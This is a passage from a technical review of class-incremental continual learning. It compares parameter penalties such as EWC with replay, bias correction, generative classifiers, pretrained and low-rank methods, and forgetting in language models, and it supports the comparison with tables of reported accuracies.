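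EFC also needs far more computation than EWC. Each learning step requires several forward and feedback passes before the activities settle, and the controller adds settings to tune. De Haan and colleagues describe the method as a proof of principle and acknowledge that current implementations scale poorly to larger networks.

### Whether better importance estimates can help

Liu and Chang changed only the penalty's importance calculation and raised accuracy on five tasks of CIFAR-100 by 29 points. De Haan and colleagues claim that parameter penalties fail in class-incremental learning however well they approximate the old curvature. Liu and Chang's result rules out a broad version of this claim, in which no change to the importances could improve a quadratic penalty.

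The narrower claim may still hold because the two experiments probably used different training losses. The interference that de Haan and colleagues analyse comes only from old classes that compete in the softmax. If only new classes compete, as in PyCIL's EWC code, there is no such interference to cancel. Liu and Chang describe their training loss only as cross-entropy, and their pseudocode covers only the importance calculation, so neither shows which classes compete. If EWC-DR inherited PyCIL's restricted softmax, its success does not show that a parameter penalty can protect old classes when they share a softmax with new ones.

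With a restricted softmax, the penalty mainly has to limit changes in the hidden layers, as in task-incremental learning, but it also has to keep new classes from outscoring old ones by accident. Better importance estimates can help limit the hidden-layer changes. They may also indirectly help prevent accidental outscoring if they keep the features and output scores close to those of earlier stages, but the loss still contains no direct comparison between classes from different tasks.

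Experiments also differ on which importance measure works best. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, MAS beat EWC by 12.8 points in Liu and Chang's experiments but by less than one point in those of Masana and colleagues. The network, the training loss and the tuning can therefore matter more than the choice of importance formula. Running EWC and EWC-DR with both kinds of softmax, with $\lambda$ tuned for each of the four combinations, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the importances.

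EWC-DR's final accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls as the same 100 classes are split equally into more tasks, from 46.89% with five tasks to 29.41% with ten and 18.00% with twenty. With five tasks, each class trains alongside 19 of the other 99 classes, compared with 9 when there are ten tasks and 4 when there are twenty. Longer sequences also give the network more opportunities to forget, so the drop cannot be attributed only to the missing comparisons between classes in different tasks.

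## Experiments that supply a comparison between old and new classes

Replay mixes a few stored images of old classes, called exemplars, into the training data for new classes. If the network is learning 8s and gives an exemplar of a 0 a high score as an 8, the loss rises. If penalty methods fail mainly because they lack this comparison between old and new classes, adding exemplars should help them even when the penalty stays the same.

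### Penalties with exemplars

Chaudhry and colleagues added exemplars to EWC and SI and tested them without task identity. They kept 10 images per class on Split MNIST, about 0.2% of the data, and 25 per class on CIFAR-100, or 5%. RWalk, their combination of the two penalties, used the same exemplars. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Split MNIST, no exemplars | Split MNIST, 10 per class | CIFAR-100, no exemplars | CIFAR-100, 25 per class |
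|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 73.7 | 10.2 | 12.9 |
| EWC | 55.8 | 79.7 | 23.1 | 33.6 |
| SI | 57.6 | 78.7 | 22.8 | 33.6 |
| RWalk | – | 82.5 | – | 34.0 |

On Split MNIST, the penalty strengths were the same with and without exemplars, so EWC's 24-point gain came from the exemplars alone. Most of that gain came from learning the new digits better. EWC's intransigence on the last task fell from 0.77 to 0.22, while its forgetting score rose from 0.08 to 0.14. Part of that rise comes from how forgetting is measured, because a network that hardly learns a class can't lose much accuracy on it later.

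Fine-tuning gained even more on the digits, 36 points, which cut EWC's lead from 18 points to 6. On CIFAR-100 it gained less than 3 points, and the penalties remained far ahead. Chaudhry's group found that fine-tuning matched the penalties at about 20 exemplars per class on MNIST and 200 per class on CIFAR-100, which is 40% of that dataset.

Masana and colleagues reached a different result on CIFAR-100 with a 32-layer network. They tested a memory that grew by 20 images with each new class and a memory fixed at 2,000 images. The fixed memory held 200 images per class after the first of ten tasks and 20 per class after the last.

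| Method | No exemplars | 20 per class | 2,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.1 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| EWC | 13.1 | 25.4 | 28.1 |
| SI | 13.6 | 17.3 | 18.5 |
| MAS | 13.9 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| RWalk | 14.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| LwF | 30.2 | 27.2 | 30.8 |
| LwM | 21.9 | 32.3 | 37.4 |

The fixed memory more than doubled EWC's accuracy, but fine-tuning with the same images ended almost 10 points higher. The EWC penalty, which had added 3 points without exemplars, therefore reduced accuracy when they were used, plausibly because separating old classes from new ones requires changing weights that the penalty keeps close to their old values. LwF gained almost nothing from the fixed memory and lost 3 points with the growing one.

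The two studies used similar numbers of exemplars per class but different networks, and neither explains why they disagree about combining a penalty with exemplars. Masana's group also found cases where the combination worked. For example, EWC with exemplars beat fine-tuning with exemplars on a sequence of faces from 1,000 people, learned 40 people at a time. Both studies agree that exemplars raise the accuracy of parameter penalties, which supports the idea that these penalties fail partly because they lack a comparison between old and new classes. The size of the gain is harder to interpret in the second study, because it also recommends changing the softmax, which covers only the current classes when there are no exemplars and all classes when there are.

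The choice of images also affects accuracy. After ten tasks, fine-tuning reached 37.1% with randomly chosen exemplars but 20.4% with exemplars close to the network's decision boundaries. EWC reached 26.1% and 10.6% respectively. An image near the boundary between two old classes may not be near the boundary with a class that arrives later, and a few unusual images represent their class poorly.

### What a small buffer does alone

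DER++, or dark experience replay, stores old images with their labels and the outputs the network gave at the time, then trains on both. It uses no parameter penalty. In the February 2026 experiments by de Haan and colleagues, it stored 200 images in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Task identity known: fine-tuning | DER++ | Unknown: fine-tuning | DER++ | Joint training |
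|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 98.1 | 98.6 | 19.3 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 19.6 | 62.3 | 92.2 |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 28.0 | 39.0 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 60.0 |

Without the task identity, DER++ closed 66% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training on the digits, 59% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on Tiny-ImageNet. By the end of training, the buffer could hold only about one image for each of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes, compared with 20 per class on the other two datasets.

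Replay also protects old classes against ordinary forgetting, so its gains cannot be credited only to the comparison between old and new classes. Accuracy with the task identity given helps separate the two effects. On the two ten-class datasets, DER++ barely changed accuracy within tasks, which was already above 95%, but raised accuracy across tasks by 52 and 43 points. Remembering better how to tell a 0 from a 1 cannot account for gains of that size. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy within tasks rose by 11 points, so reduced forgetting probably accounted for more of replay's benefit there.

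These scores also depend on the network. In the 2022 experiments by Kim and colleagues, DER++ reached 95.3% on Split MNIST, again with 200 stored images but with a convolutional network instead of one with two small hidden layers.

### Correcting the scores of the new classes

Even with replay, a training batch usually contains many more new images than old ones, so the network still favours the new classes. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, correct this with a method called BiC, for bias correction. It first trains the whole network on the new images and most of the exemplars, using a classification loss and a distillation loss like that of LwF. It then freezes the network and adjusts the logits $o_k$ with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

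$$q_k = \begin{cases} o_k & \text{if class } k \text{ is old},\\ \alpha\, o_k + \beta & \text{if class } k \text{ is new}. \end{cases}$$

Suppose an image of an old class scores 5 on its own class and 7 on a new one. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=-1$, the new class's score falls to 4.6, so the network classifies the image correctly.

BiC fits the two numbers on images held out of the first step, with the same number per class. Exemplars used for training are unsuitable because the network has already fitted them closely, so its scores on them no longer show how it scores unfamiliar images of the same classes. A few images are enough to fit two numbers. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, with 2,000 exemplars and five tasks of 20 classes, BiC held out a tenth of the exemplars, or two to three images per old class in the last stage. Holding out four tenths lowered the final accuracy from 56.7% to 51.2%,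 because fewer exemplars remained for training.

Without the correction, the network scored 40.3%. Refitting its entire output layer on all the training data, including old images that a continual learner would have discarded, raised the score to 60.9%. The correction recovered 16.4 of those 20.6 points, or about 80%.

The correction tests the old-versus-new comparison more specifically than adding exemplars does. As long as $\alpha$ is positive, it preserves the ranking within the old classes and within the new classes, so it can fix a wrong answer only by changing whether an old or a new class scores highest. It also leaves the features unchanged, so it cannot restore any that the network has lost. Some of the 16-point difference may still come from better training in later stages, since the method makes a correction after every stage.

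The size of the effect is uncertain. When Masana and colleagues repeated the test with the same split and number of exemplars, fine-tuning reached 40.9%, close to Wu's uncorrected networks, but BiC reached only 45.7%. This time BiC over-corrected, and the network favoured the earlier tasks. EEIL, which ends each stage with a short round of training on equal numbers of images per class, did slightly better at 47.6%.

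Making the scores of old and new classes comparable is not always enough. Masana's group also trained networks on flowers, indoor scenes, birds, cars, aircraft and human actions in turn, with five exemplars per class. No method clearly beat fine-tuning with exemplars, even those that correct the bias. They attribute this to confusion between classes that the network had not learned to separate, which rescaling the scores cannot fix.

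### Generated images of old classes

Replaying generated images of old classes supplies the same kind of comparison as exemplars without storing any real images, as long as the generated images resemble the real ones.

The generator must also learn the classes in stages, so it can forget them too. If its 0s become less like real 0s after each stage, the classifier learns to separate 8s from poor imitations of 0s. According to van de Ven and colleagues, replaying generated images works well for simple inputs such as digits but less well for natural photographs. Methods that do better on photographs usually generate hidden features instead, which requires a pretrained network or a long initial training phase.

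*Frugal Incremental Generative Modeling using Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes a small generator that learns to produce images of a requested class. As new classes arrive, the training restricts changes to the generator so that it can still produce the old ones. The method then trains a classifier on the generated images as if all the tasks were available together.

### One model or template for each class

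Another approach postpones the comparison until test time. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each class $y$ given an image $x$. During the last stage of Split MNIST, every training image is an 8 or a 9, so the data in front of the network support always answering 8 or 9. A generative classifier learns $p(x\mid y)$ instead, which describes how likely an image is given its class. At test time it applies Bayes' rule:

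$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)\,p(j)}.$$

The last stage contains only 8s and 9s, but its 8s are still a fair sample of 8s. Only the class frequencies $p(y)$ are misleading, and van de Ven and colleagues point out that a learner can correct them by counting labels or by assuming all classes are equally common. They describe the method as turning a class-incremental problem into a task-incremental one, in which each task is to model a single class.

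The scores of separately trained models are comparable because each $p(x\mid y)$ is a probability density, which must sum to one over all possible images. Raising the density for 8s on some images therefore means lowering it on others, whereas the logits of a restricted softmax can rise on every image.

The four-point example by Lesort and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose each class has a bell-shaped density of the same width, centred on its mean $\mu_c$. After dropping the terms that are equal for all classes, the logarithm of the density is

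$$\langle x,\mu_c\rangle-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

This is an ordinary output unit, with the class mean as its weights and a fixed offset. Each class has only one point, so that point is also its mean:

| Point | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_0=[-1,1]$ | 1 | −1 | −4 | −5.5 |
| $X_1=[1,1]$ | −1 | 1 | −4 | −11.5 |
| $X_2=[0,-2]$ | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| $X_3=[-3,-2]$ | 0 | −6 | 2 | 6.5 |

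All four points score highest on their own class, even though each class's weights depend only on that class. When each task trained its two classes against each other, the classifier mislabelled all four. Correct labels are guaranteed here because every point coincides with its class mean. Real classes spread out and overlap, and a single mean may describe them poorly.

A stored mean is a template for its class and remains valid only while the features stay the same. Streaming linear discriminant analysis therefore uses the features of a frozen network, which cannot learn new ones. iCaRL lets the hidden layers change and recomputes each template from exemplars, so it has to keep images.

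The generative classifier by van de Ven's group avoids drifting features by giving every class a separate variational autoencoder. Each autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network that reconstructs images from codes. To estimate how likely a test image is under one class, the method draws 10,000 codes from that class's encoder and combines the decoder's results. Choosing among ten classes therefore takes 100,000 decoder evaluations per image. For CIFAR-100, the classes share pretrained lower layers, and the autoencoders model the features from those layers instead of the pixels.

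This classifier ended within 5 points of joint training on both datasets in the 2022 comparison. Part of its success comes from having separate parameters for each class, which rules out forgetting. But HAT's low accuracy without the task identity showed that protecting parameters is not enough, so it probably also matters that this classifier's scores are comparable across classes. Those scores depend on how well each class is modelled. If the autoencoder for 8s fits its images badly, real 8s get low likelihoods and are classified as better-modelled digits.

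Recent image generators have reduced the computation required. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) uses a model that builds an image from coarse to fine detail and can calculate the image's likelihood directly. Computation still grows with the number of classes, so the method first rules out unlikely classes using the coarsest levels, which contain only 55 of the 680 pieces that represent an image. On 100 ImageNet classes, it used 89 times less computation than a diffusion-based classifier and came within one percentage point of its accuracy. The paper also reports that the method learns classes incrementally without replay.

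The original likelihood training does not require comparing classes, but Chen's group suspects that it makes too little use of the class labels. To improve accuracy, the group fine-tunes the model to make each image less likely under wrong labels, which reintroduces a comparison between classes. A model that receives classes in stages could make this comparison only with labels it has already seen.

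### Protecting each task and recognising foreign inputs

A network can also keep a separate classifier for each task and train each one to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. Kim and colleagues, who split the problem into choosing the task and choosing a class within it, tested this by combining two existing kinds of method. The first kind, which includes HAT and SupSup, prevents forgetting. SupSup does so by finding an isolated part of the network for each task. The second kind, CSI, trains each task's classifier to detect inputs from outside its classes.

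CSI needs no images from other tasks because it uses rotated copies of the training images instead. It trains the network to tell these copies from the originals, and also uses a loss that groups images of the same class together. This requires the network to learn more about its classes than the few features that separate them from each other. At test time, the method compares the outputs of all the tasks and predicts the class with the highest output.

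The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. HAT and its combination with CSI store no images, while DER++ stores 200 on the ten-class datasets and 2,000 on the others.

| Dataset and number of tasks | Task identity known: HAT | HAT with CSI | Unknown: HAT | HAT with CSI | DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 81.9 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 62.7 | 87.8 | 66.0 |
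| CIFAR-100, 10 | 84.0 | 92.0 | 41.1 | 63.3 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 85.0 | 94.3 | 25.6 | 54.6 | 46.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 35.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 29.8 | 47.1 | 30.5 |

CSI also improved accuracy within tasks, so better task prediction explains only part of the gain. Both scores come from the same outputs, so the two effects can be separated. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, HAT classified 84.0% of images correctly within their task. When it had to choose among the classes of all tasks, 49% of those images were still correct, giving a final score of 41.1%. With CSI, the accuracy within tasks was 92.0% and the share still correct was 69%, giving a final score of about 63%. If that share had stayed at 49%, the better classification within tasks would have raised the final score to only about 45%. Roughly 18 of the 22 points gained therefore came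 from fewer mistakes between tasks.

SupSup improved similarly, from 44.6% to 65.1% on the same test. Kim's group also tried correcting each task's outputs with a scale and an offset, fitted on stored images as in BiC. This raised HAT with CSI by only 1.9 points, to 65.2%, which suggests that mismatched scales were not its main remaining problem. But on five tasks of Tiny-ImageNet, the same correction added 6.0 points.

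Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, build on the narrower requirement that a model only has to tell each task from the others it has learned. Their method, TPL, compares how likely an image is under task $t$ with how likely it is under all the other tasks:

$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{other}}(x)}.$$

An example from the paper shows why the denominator matters. Suppose the inputs of one task are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the other tasks with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An input of 0 is the most typical of the first task, but it is ten times as likely under the others. An input of 1 is less typical of the first task but almost certainly belongs to it. A detector that uses only $p_t$ wrongly ranks 0 as more likely than 1 to belong to the first task.

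TPL protects old tasks with HAT and keeps exemplars. While training a new task, it puts the exemplars of earlier tasks in an extra class called "other". At test time it estimates $p_t$ from the distance between the image's features and the nearest class mean of the task. It estimates $p_{\text{other}}$ from the distance to the nearest exemplars of all other tasks, including later ones. This provides a comparison between the first task's classes and later classes, which were not available when the first task was trained. TPL also uses the highest logit within each task.

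When trained from scratch, TPL averaged 57.5% across splits of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 39.5% for HAT and 46.5% for DER++. Lin's group also used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with 389 classes removed because they resembled the test classes. With this model, HAT averaged 63.4%, HAT with the likelihood ratio 71.3%, the complete TPL method 76.2% and joint training 81.3%. With half as many exemplars, TPL lost less than one point and DER++ lost almost five, perhaps because TPL relies on HAT rather than on the exemplars to prevent forgetting.

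### When old images cannot be kept

Privacy rules can forbid storing old images, as in the hospital example, and Masana and colleagues add that robots may have too little memory to store them. Replay also requires retraining on old data at every stage. Each added image helps less as the memory grows. In Masana and colleagues' experiments, doubling BiC's memory from 10 to 20 images per class gained 6.2 points, and doubling it again gained 4.8.

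Public images can partly replace private ones. DMC trains a separate network on the new classes, then trains a combined network to reproduce the outputs of both the old and the new network on unlabelled images from another collection. Before combining the outputs, it shifts each network's logits to average zero. DMC can thus fit scores for old and new classes on the same images, but the images have no labels to show which network is right. It still scored lower than LwF, which used no extra images.

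HAT with CSI stores no images, but it needs task boundaries during training, and its network required 44.6 million parameters for twenty tasks of CIFAR-100. SupSup with CSI needed 11.6 million. A generative classifier with a separate model for each class can learn from a stream without task boundaries, but each new class requires another model.

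## Tests on pretrained networks and language models

Many of the networks in these experiments started from random weights, so they learned their features from whichever classes arrived first. A network pretrained on a large and varied collection already has features that separate many of the later classes. Even if colour is enough to solve each task, as in Lesort and colleagues' example of cats and dogs, a network pretrained on a thousand kinds of object can probably tell a cat from a dog before the first task begins. Each task then requires smaller changes to the hidden layers, and a stronger penalty can be applied to those changes without preventing the network from learning.

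However, pretraining doesn't supply the output weights for the new classes. The network still learns those in stages, and EWC scored only 20.9% on CIFAR-10 with de Haan and colleagues' frozen, pretrained encoder.

### The same penalties with and without pretraining

Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, trained an 18-layer residual network on ten tasks of CIFAR-100, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. They gave the network a single expanding head and stored no images. They used a separate yes-or-no probability for each class instead of a softmax, which they consider nearly equivalent to the labels trick. The output penalty is a form of LwF, and the feature penalty similarly limits changes in the hidden features on new images. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, when the network is not given the task identity.

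| Method | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Output penalty | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| Output and feature penalties | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Output penalty and EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Output penalty and L2 | 21.6 | 35.6 |

Pretraining did not help fine-tuning and helped the output penalty alone only a little, but it reversed the effect of adding a parameter penalty on the final score. When training started from random weights, EWC and L2 lowered the score because they made new tasks harder to learn, even though they reduced forgetting. When it started from ImageNet weights, forgetting was about the same, but accuracy on each new task was much higher. The pretrained network already had useful features, so it lost less by staying close to its old weights.

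Only the results from pretrained networks support Smith and colleagues' claim to have disproved the assumption that parameter penalties fail in class-incremental learning. Starting from random weights, EWC without the output penalty scored 7.7%, slightly below fine-tuning, even with the softmax removed. Even with pretraining, parameter penalties scored far below joint training from random weights, which reached 56.2%.

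A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet gave much better results. Smith's group trained it in ten tasks on ImageNet-R, whose 200 classes include cartoons and graffiti, and updated only the output layer and the projection matrices in the attention layers. Fine-tuning without a penalty scored 10.1% with an ordinary output layer and 48.9% with the version that prompt methods use, so changing the output layer added 39 points. With the better output layer, EWC reached 64.7%, L2 76.1% and joint training 77.1%. EWC therefore closed 56% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training, and L2 closed 96%.

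L2 treats all weights as equally important, but it can pull them towards their pretrained values during the first task. EWC cannot start until that task is over, because it has no importance values before then. Smith and colleagues suggest that L2 did better because it preserves general features that later tasks will need.

### Low-rank modules and prompts

Full EWC takes a lot of memory for a large pretrained network because it stores two extra numbers per parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer parameters by freezing a weight matrix and learning a change to it, $\Delta W = AB$, where $A$ is tall and narrow and $B$ is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and a rank of 10, LoRA trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

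Most continual learning methods based on LoRA add a module for every task. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, instead train one shared module with an EWC penalty and merge it into the network after each task. Their method, EWC-LoRA, penalises the change in the full weight matrix:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2.$$

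Penalising $A$ and $B$ separately ignores that the weights depend on their product. On CIFAR-100, this simpler version scored 86.4%, compared with 87.9% for EWC-LoRA.

The comparison used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. DomainNet has 345 classes in six visual styles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that ImageNet classifiers often misclassify. The table gives final class-incremental accuracy in per cent, after five tasks on DomainNet and ten on the other datasets.

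| Method | What it trains | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The network, without protection | 79.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 32.9 |
| L2P | Prompts | 83.2 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 42.9 |
| DualPrompt | Prompts | 81.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 45.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | Prompts | 86.3 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 45.4 |
| InfLoRA | Low-rank modules | 86.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| SD-LoRA | Low-rank modules | 86.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
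| CL-LoRA | Low-rank modules | 87.7 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| Plain LoRA | Low-rank changes, without protection | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| EWC-LoRA | One shared module with a penalty | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| Joint training | All data at once | 92.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

Even fine-tuning scored 79.1% on CIFAR-100, so the collapse to the last task, which would leave at most 10%, no longer occurred. EWC-LoRA closed about half of the gap between plain LoRA and joint training on the first three datasets and 80% of it on ImageNet-A. As the number of CIFAR-100 tasks rose from five to twenty, EWC-LoRA's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.5%, a much smaller drop than that of EWC-DR trained from random weights.

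These results don't show that the penalty enables a network to separate classes it never saw together. ImageNet-21K probably includes most of the kinds of object in these tests, and ImageNet-R consists of ImageNet classes in other styles, so the network may have learned to separate many of these classes during pretraining. The output layer may also explain part of the improvement, as it did in the experiment by Smith's group, because Zheng and colleagues' loss formula doesn't specify whether the softmax includes old classes.

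No method in the table receives the task identity at test time. EWC-LoRA doesn't need to infer it, because it uses one set of weights for every image. InfLoRA and SD-LoRA learn separate weight changes for each task but apply them all together, so they don't need to infer the task either.

Prompts are short lists of trainable vectors that a frozen transformer processes along with the image. L2P and DualPrompt use the frozen network's features to choose the prompts that best match an image. Some of DualPrompt's prompts are task-specific, so choosing among them amounts to guessing the task. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) mixes its prompts in proportions that depend on the image and classifies with a single expanding head. Smith and colleagues warn that prompt methods assume the pretrained encoder can already separate the data in the sequence. If it can't, the network may process an image with unsuitable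 prompts.

### Class averages on frozen features

A simpler approach trains nothing. It passes the training images of each class $c$ through a frozen network $\phi$, stores their average features $\mu_c$, and assigns a new image to the class whose average points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c\ \text{seen so far}} \frac{\langle \phi(x),\mu_c\rangle}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}.$$

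*Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the nearest-average classifier the prevailing one for class-incremental learning with pretrained networks. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) uses a version for skin lesions that picks the nearest average by ordinary distance. Both versions compare the image with every class at once, so they don't have to infer the task. Adding a class leaves the other averages unchanged, so the classifier doesn't forget earlier classes.

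An average says nothing about how the features within a class vary together. *TAP* (2026) describes an extension that also accumulates the products of the features, after a random projection and a nonlinear transformation. If $\phi$ now stands for the transformed features, the standard least-squares solution for the output weights of class $c$ is

$$w_c = \Big(\sum_{x}\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top+\rho I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{x\ \text{in class } c}\phi(x),$$

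where $\rho$ is a small constant. Both sums can grow one image at a time, and their order makes no difference. After the last task, the weights are therefore the same as if this output layer had trained on all the data at once. The first sum is the matrix that made an exact penalty possible for fixed features and squared error.

Another extension stores a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class, which describes how its features scatter around the average. The logarithm of a bell-shaped density, apart from a constant, is then

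$$-\tfrac12(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c.$$

The last term corrects for the volume of the distribution. Without it, a widely scattered class would seem close to too many images. *TAP* uses both distance and volume to make scores more comparable across classes. It also moves each class's covariance towards a shared one, because a covariance estimated from a few images is unreliable. Stored averages and covariances can also help a network that keeps training. *Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2026) uses them to rebalance the classifier between old and new classes, which provides the missing comparison between those classes without storing images.

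The frozen features limit all classifiers of this kind. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, Kim and Choi (2026) protected old knowledge while continuing to train a whole vision transformer on ImageNet-R. Freezing its hidden layers after the first task instead lowered final accuracy by 10.9 points.

### When the prompt reveals the task

A language model generates its answer from one fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output layer has one unit per token and doesn't grow when new labels arrive. The probability of a label with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ is

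$$p(\text{label}\mid\text{prompt})=\prod_i p(t_i\mid\text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Every softmax covers all tokens, as in a single-head network with all its units active from the start, so training on new labels can lower the scores of old ones.

The prompt can still make the test resemble task-incremental learning. Suppose a model first learns to answer "Is this review positive or negative?" and then "What is the topic of this article?" Each question indicates which set of labels applies, so the input includes the task identity. The model could still answer the first question with a topic, but it can learn not to, because the two questions produce different hidden features. Because of this difference, training on topics also has less effect on the scores for "positive" and "negative".

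The text can reveal the task even without an explicit question. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on four text-classification datasets in turn, including DBpedia encyclopaedia entries and Amazon reviews, which are easy to tell apart. Averaged over three task orders, LoRA without protection scored 79.7%, LwF 79.9%, EWC 80.9% and replay 81.1%. EWC roughly halved the average loss on earlier tasks, from 3.4 points to 1.6, but there was little forgetting to prevent. Forgetting can be much greater with another model. Unprotected LoRA on Mistral-7B lost 15.1 points on earlier tasks in one of the three orders.

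Zheng and colleagues also tested EWC-LoRA on a standard sequence of text-classification datasets. With T5-large, it averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, which encourages the modules of different tasks to use different directions. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 63.1% and 60.0%. These results show that a parameter penalty can compete with separate modules on language tasks. They don't show how much of the forgetting the penalty prevents, because they don't include unprotected or joint training.

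### When new labels have no such cue

The test becomes class-incremental when one dataset's labels arrive in stages and the prompt is the same for all of them. For example, a bank's assistant might first learn to recognise questions about lost cards and later questions about stolen cards. Both kinds of question come from the same customers in the same style, so the model has to tell them apart by meaning.

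Momeni, Mazumder and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with Mistral-7B in *In-context Continual Learning Assisted by an External Continual Learner*, without giving the model the task identity. The CLINC, Banking and HWU datasets contain requests to assistants, labelled by what the user wants. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Tasks | Fine-tuning | EWC | InCA | Joint training |
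|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC | 150 | 10 | 51.3 | 54.2 | 94.4 | 97.6 |
| Banking | 77 | 7 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 84.9 | 92.5 |
| DBpedia | 70 | 7 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 84.2 | 95.7 |
| HWU | 64 | 8 | 38.4 | 42.7 | 86.6 | 90.4 |

EWC closed only 2% to 8% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training. Wang's group treated DBpedia as a single task, with all its classes available together. In this test, its classes arrived in seven stages, and EWC ended 55 points below joint training. Broad pretraining evidently isn't enough by itself to make the penalty effective.

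Momeni's group introduced InCA, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model first describes each text with a few tags, and a separate frozen network turns the tags into feature vectors. InCA stores the mean feature vector of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and uses them to find up to three likely classes for a new text. The language model then chooses among these classes using a summary of each, which allows a direct comparison between classes that arrived in different tasks. InCA doesn't need task identity, whereas systems with a module per task often predict it using a separate network, the uncertainty of the outputs or out-of-distribution detection.

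Newer and larger models still forget under plain fine-tuning. Kim and Choi tested ten networks in 2026, including language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One test used TACRED, whose eight tasks involve identifying how two entities in a sentence are related. Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.5% of the first task's questions correctly after learning that task, and none after learning the second. Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen3's final accuracy was 37.2% with 0.6 billion parameters and 43.3% with 8 billion.

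The table gives final accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. DeltaHippo is Kim and Choi's own method.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Hidden layers frozen after the first task | DeltaHippo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 37.6 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| FewRel | 47.5 | 80.5 | 82.9 |
| Banking77 | 29.8 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| CLINC150 | 65.2 | 93.1 | 92.5 |

Freezing works almost as well as DeltaHippo, or slightly better, when the features already separate the classes. It does worse on TACRED, where later tasks add classes that are very similar to earlier ones, such as a person's city of death after their city of residence. The model then starts giving the new label to examples of the old class. This error may barely change average accuracy because it affects only a few classes.

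After every task, DeltaHippo records the main directions of the inputs to each group of weights and restricts later updates along those directions. It also stores the average state of each class and changes the training when a new class falls too close to an old one. With Llama-3.2-1B on TACRED, the full method raised accuracy from 35.1% to 71.6%. A version without class information still reached 67.1%, so most of the gain came from better protection of the weights. Forgetting must therefore have caused much of the loss in this pretrained model, and EWC's poor results don't show that every form of parameter protection will fail. But near-duplicate classes also needed the parts that detect collisions between classes. Without them, the model recognised none of 41 test sentences about a person's state or province of residence after learning the matching class for birth, while the full method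 recognised 29 on average.

The hidden features still contain much of the lost knowledge. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) froze the hidden layers after training and refitted only the output layer. Across three models and five groups of benchmarks, refitting raised average accuracy from 11.1% to 74.7% for fine-tuning and from 40.7% to 95.6% for L2KD, a distillation method. Joint training reached 96.4%. This test could refit the output layer before evaluating each task, so it measures what the features still contain rather than class-incremental accuracy. A more practical version, which refits the layer once with about one stored example per class, gained 23.8 points on average in four tests with Llama-3.2-1B.

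Training only small modules doesn't prevent the problem either. In the same study, LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B lost between 76 and 89 points on earlier tasks, and prompt tuning never ended above about 10%. LoRA's success with vision transformers therefore doesn't carry over to language models in general.

### Importance estimates on vision-and-language tasks

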